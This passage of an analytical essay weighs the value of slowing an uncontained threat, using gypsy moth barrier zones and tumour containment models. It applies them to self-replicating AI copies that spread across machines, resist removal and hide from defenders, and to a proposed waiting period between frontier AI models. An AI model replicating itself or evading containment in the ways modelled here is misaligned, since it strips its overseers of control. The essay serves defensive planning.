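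Paying to delay the moth can be sensible even if it eventually occupies every suitable forest. If a region would lose $10 million a year once the moth arrived, a ten-year delay would save $100 million. So the fourth premise is false for any harm that builds up year by year.

Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*, worked out when slowing is the best choice. In their model, managers choose the speed of the invasion, which is negative if the pest retreats. The best speed is the one with the greatest net benefit, counting future costs and benefits for less than present ones. Net benefit can peak at two speeds, one that eradicates the pest and one that only slows its spread. So even when a little more effort would not increase the net benefit, a much larger effort might. As the pest occupies more land, the best strategy tends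 to shift from eradication to slowing, and finally to doing nothing.

*Optimizing the use of suppression zones for containment of invasive species* (2023) examines zones in which treatment reduces an invader without eliminating it, and derives criteria for when these zones are cost-effective. They make sense for the moth because it spreads mainly outwards from the area it already occupies, so managers can concentrate on the edge. AI copies that can reach any address on the internet have no such edge, although copies in a segmented network might.

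The moth example also applies poorly to a single, permanent loss. At a discount rate of 4% a year, postponing such a loss by ten years reduces its present value by about a third. Halving the copying rate in the earlier example would postpone the loss by only 47 days, which reduces its present value by 0.5%. Those extra days would be worth something, but few people would regard a delay of weeks as a meaningful reduction if they then permanently lost control over their own future. The fourth premise is nearly true for such losses, and the case for slowing depends on what people do with the time.

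### Containing a threat instead of eliminating it

Slowing has so far been described as a second-best choice for defenders who cannot eliminate the threat, but some cancer researchers argue that trying to eliminate a tumour can be worse than containing it. A large tumour probably includes a few cells that resist any given drug. The highest tolerable dose kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with more space and nutrients, so they grow faster. A lower dose that keeps the tumour at a constant size leaves many sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones.

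Viossat and Noble (2021), in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, proved that containment keeps a tumour below a given size for the longest possible time if some cells are fully resistant and a larger number of sensitive cells always slows their growth. Resistant cells do not need to be weaker in any other way. The proof covers an idealised treatment with no limit on the dose, but simulations with a limit gave similar results. For one set of typical values, the times in days were:

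| Treatment | Until the tumour exceeds its starting size | Until it exceeds a tolerable size | Until it reaches a lethal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77 | 226 |
| Maximum dose throughout | 236 | 314 | 463 |
| Containment at the starting size | 318 | 418 | 568 |
| Containment at the largest tolerable size | 0 | 580 | 767 |

In this model, a tumour becomes lethal at 50 times its starting size. Compared with the maximum dose, containing the tumour at its starting size delays that point by 105 days, and letting it grow to a tolerable size before containing it delays that point by 304 days. Viossat and Noble still recommend testing containment at the starting size first, because a larger tumour could spread to other organs or produce more aggressive cells.

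In all four rows of the table, the tumour eventually becomes lethal. Containing it forever would require much stronger competition from the sensitive cells. Each sensitive cell would have to inhibit resistant growth more than another resistant cell does, and the resistant population would have to shrink when it was rare in a tumour of tolerable size. With the table's values, if a fully resistant tumour could grow as large as a sensitive one, one sensitive cell would have to inhibit resistant growth as much as about 29 resistant cells do.

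Clinical evidence for tumor containment is still limited. A small trial in advanced prostate cancer had promising results using, on average, less than half the maximum cumulative dose, but *Tumor containment for Norton-Simon models* (2022) notes that other researchers have debated that trial. It also lists further trials in prostate cancer, melanoma, ovarian cancer and rhabdomyosarcoma. A separate mathematical analysis, described by ecancer, found that containment works better in some situations and that aggressive treatment might be best in others. Andrew Read, who also led the experiments on vaccinated chickens, co-wrote that analysis.

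#### Could containment work for AI copies?

Containment would help against AI copies only if ordinary copies hindered resistant ones, which the defenders' measures do not affect. This could happen if suitable machines were scarce and each could host only one copy. Suppose ordinary copies have an R of 3 and a resistant variant has an R of 2. If ordinary copies occupy 67% of the machines, only a third are free, so the variant's R falls to 0.67 and it declines. If defenders then remove every ordinary copy, the variant's R returns to 2 and it spreads until it occupies half of the machines.

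Leaving some ordinary copies in place to keep the variant from growing would not reduce the number of occupied machines. Defenders would have to leave ordinary copies on at least half of the machines, which is the share the variant would occupy by itself. Permanent containment would make sense only if ordinary copies did less harm than the variant or kept it out more effectively than its own copies do. Viossat and Noble found the same condition for tumours. A smaller ordinary population could still slow the variant. If it occupied a quarter of the machines, the variant's R would be 1.5 instead of 2.

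Competition is probably weak early in an outbreak, because most suitable machines are still free. Removing ordinary copies would then do little to help resistant ones. An ordinary copy could even help a resistant one spread if they shared stolen passwords, as copies of Guan and colleagues' worm did. Viossat and Noble expect containment to do worse than the maximum dose if resistant cells do not compete with sensitive ones, or if growth is faster than exponential. The cooperating agents in Crawley and Tanaka's model grow faster than exponentially.

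A patient can live for some time with a tumour that stays below a certain size. Whether a population of AI copies also has a tolerable size depends on what a single copy can do. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing an irreversible loss, a population that defenders held at 1,000 copies for ten years would have a 97% chance of causing one. Containment is more plausible for copies that can only waste computing power or send spam. Even then, defenders would need a reliable count of the copies to adjust their measures as the population changed. That count would be hard to get because copies are easier to hide than tumours.

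### How slowing can make things worse

Even if all four premises were true, the measure would be harmless apart from its cost. Critics of slowing sometimes go further and argue that it increases the danger, partly because the threat may become more capable with time. The small models in Zhou and Freeman's tests learned from notes that earlier copies had left, and a replicator could also install better open-weight models as developers released them. If the copying rate rose by 1% a day, the deadline for starting to remove 5,000 copies a day would be about day 13 without a measure and day 33 with copying halved. Halving would then gain 20 days, instead of the 34 it gains when the copying rate is constant.

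Slowing still helps in this example, because defenders get more time than they lose. It would not help if the threat improved faster than the defence did. The benefit also depends on how the threat learns. If copies learn from their attempts, slowing them means they make fewer attempts and learn less. If they benefit from progress elsewhere, such as newly published models, every day of delay helps them whether or not they are copying.

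A delay can also cause progress to build up and arrive all at once later. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that AI developers test each new model for a fixed period before using it in their own work. The proposal lets training continue during the testing period, partly because delaying training would lead to an "algorithmic overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the next model could then improve in one large step. Safety staff might find that harder to handle than several small steps.

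Slowing an outbreak can also delay its detection. Suppose defenders notice the copies only when there are 10,000 of them. Without a measure to slow copying, the population reaches that size in 13 days, after about 28,000 copy-days of activity. If the measure halves the copying rate, the population takes 37 days to reach that size and accumulates about 79,000 copy-days. If harm is proportional to copy-days, the measure has nearly tripled the harm done before anyone responds. A throttle that works automatically should therefore be paired with a way to detect the copies it slows.

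The costs of a partial measure also build up. The measure has no natural end date, since the threat returns to its old growth rate when defenders lift it. In the earlier example of a long decline, a strong measure reduced 10,000 copies to one in 92 days. Even at five times the daily cost, it would cost less in total than a partial measure kept in place for more than 460 days.

Perhaps the most worrying possibility is that partial success weakens the will to finish. Halving the copying rate at the start would leave about 575 active copies on day 14 instead of 13,400. A manager who saw that number could reasonably think the problem was under control and reassign staff, even though the deadline on day 48 would still be approaching. Some internet providers may have made a similar mistake with Conficker. Delay can also strengthen the will to finish, because people sometimes need time to accept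 that a threat is serious and agree on a response. Defenders could limit complacency by reporting the growth rate and the days left until the deadline alongside the number of copies.

### A waiting period between AI models

The same test applies to AI development, in which each generation of models helps to build the next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for slowing down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The first premise holds, because research continues during the wait with the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) therefore estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only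 about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted by 37 days. The second premise is plausible for a loss of control over superintelligent AI, though Amodei believes that the right choices can make such risks very small. As for the fourth, a few months' delay would be worth little against a permanent loss, and it would also postpone AI's benefits. The case for the wait therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Companies can use extra time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international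 agreement. Lifland still supports the waiting period as a first step and would make it longer. If Lifland is right that many years are needed, a wait of 60 to 90 days can change the outcome only by helping to bring about such an agreement or a longer slowdown.

### When the argument holds

The argument holds when a threat is already too large to die out by chance and has enough targets to reach the size at which the loss occurs. The loss must also be permanent, and so large that a few extra weeks or months are worth little in comparison. Finally, defenders must have almost no prospect of getting a measure that reverses the threat's growth before the slowed threat reaches that size. A replicator might meet all of these conditions if it has spread across the internet, improves as quickly as the defences against it, and leaves copies that nobody can find.

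Slowing unsafe behaviour that spreads among one company's agents is usually worthwhile, because the company can stop the agents if it has time to notice. In less clear cases, the answer depends on whether a measure that could reverse the threat will be ready before the slowed threat becomes too large to reverse. Defenders who propose to slow a threat should be able to say what they are waiting for and roughly when they expect it. If they can't, the third premise may well be true, and they would do better to spend at least part of their effort developing a measure that could bring R below 1.
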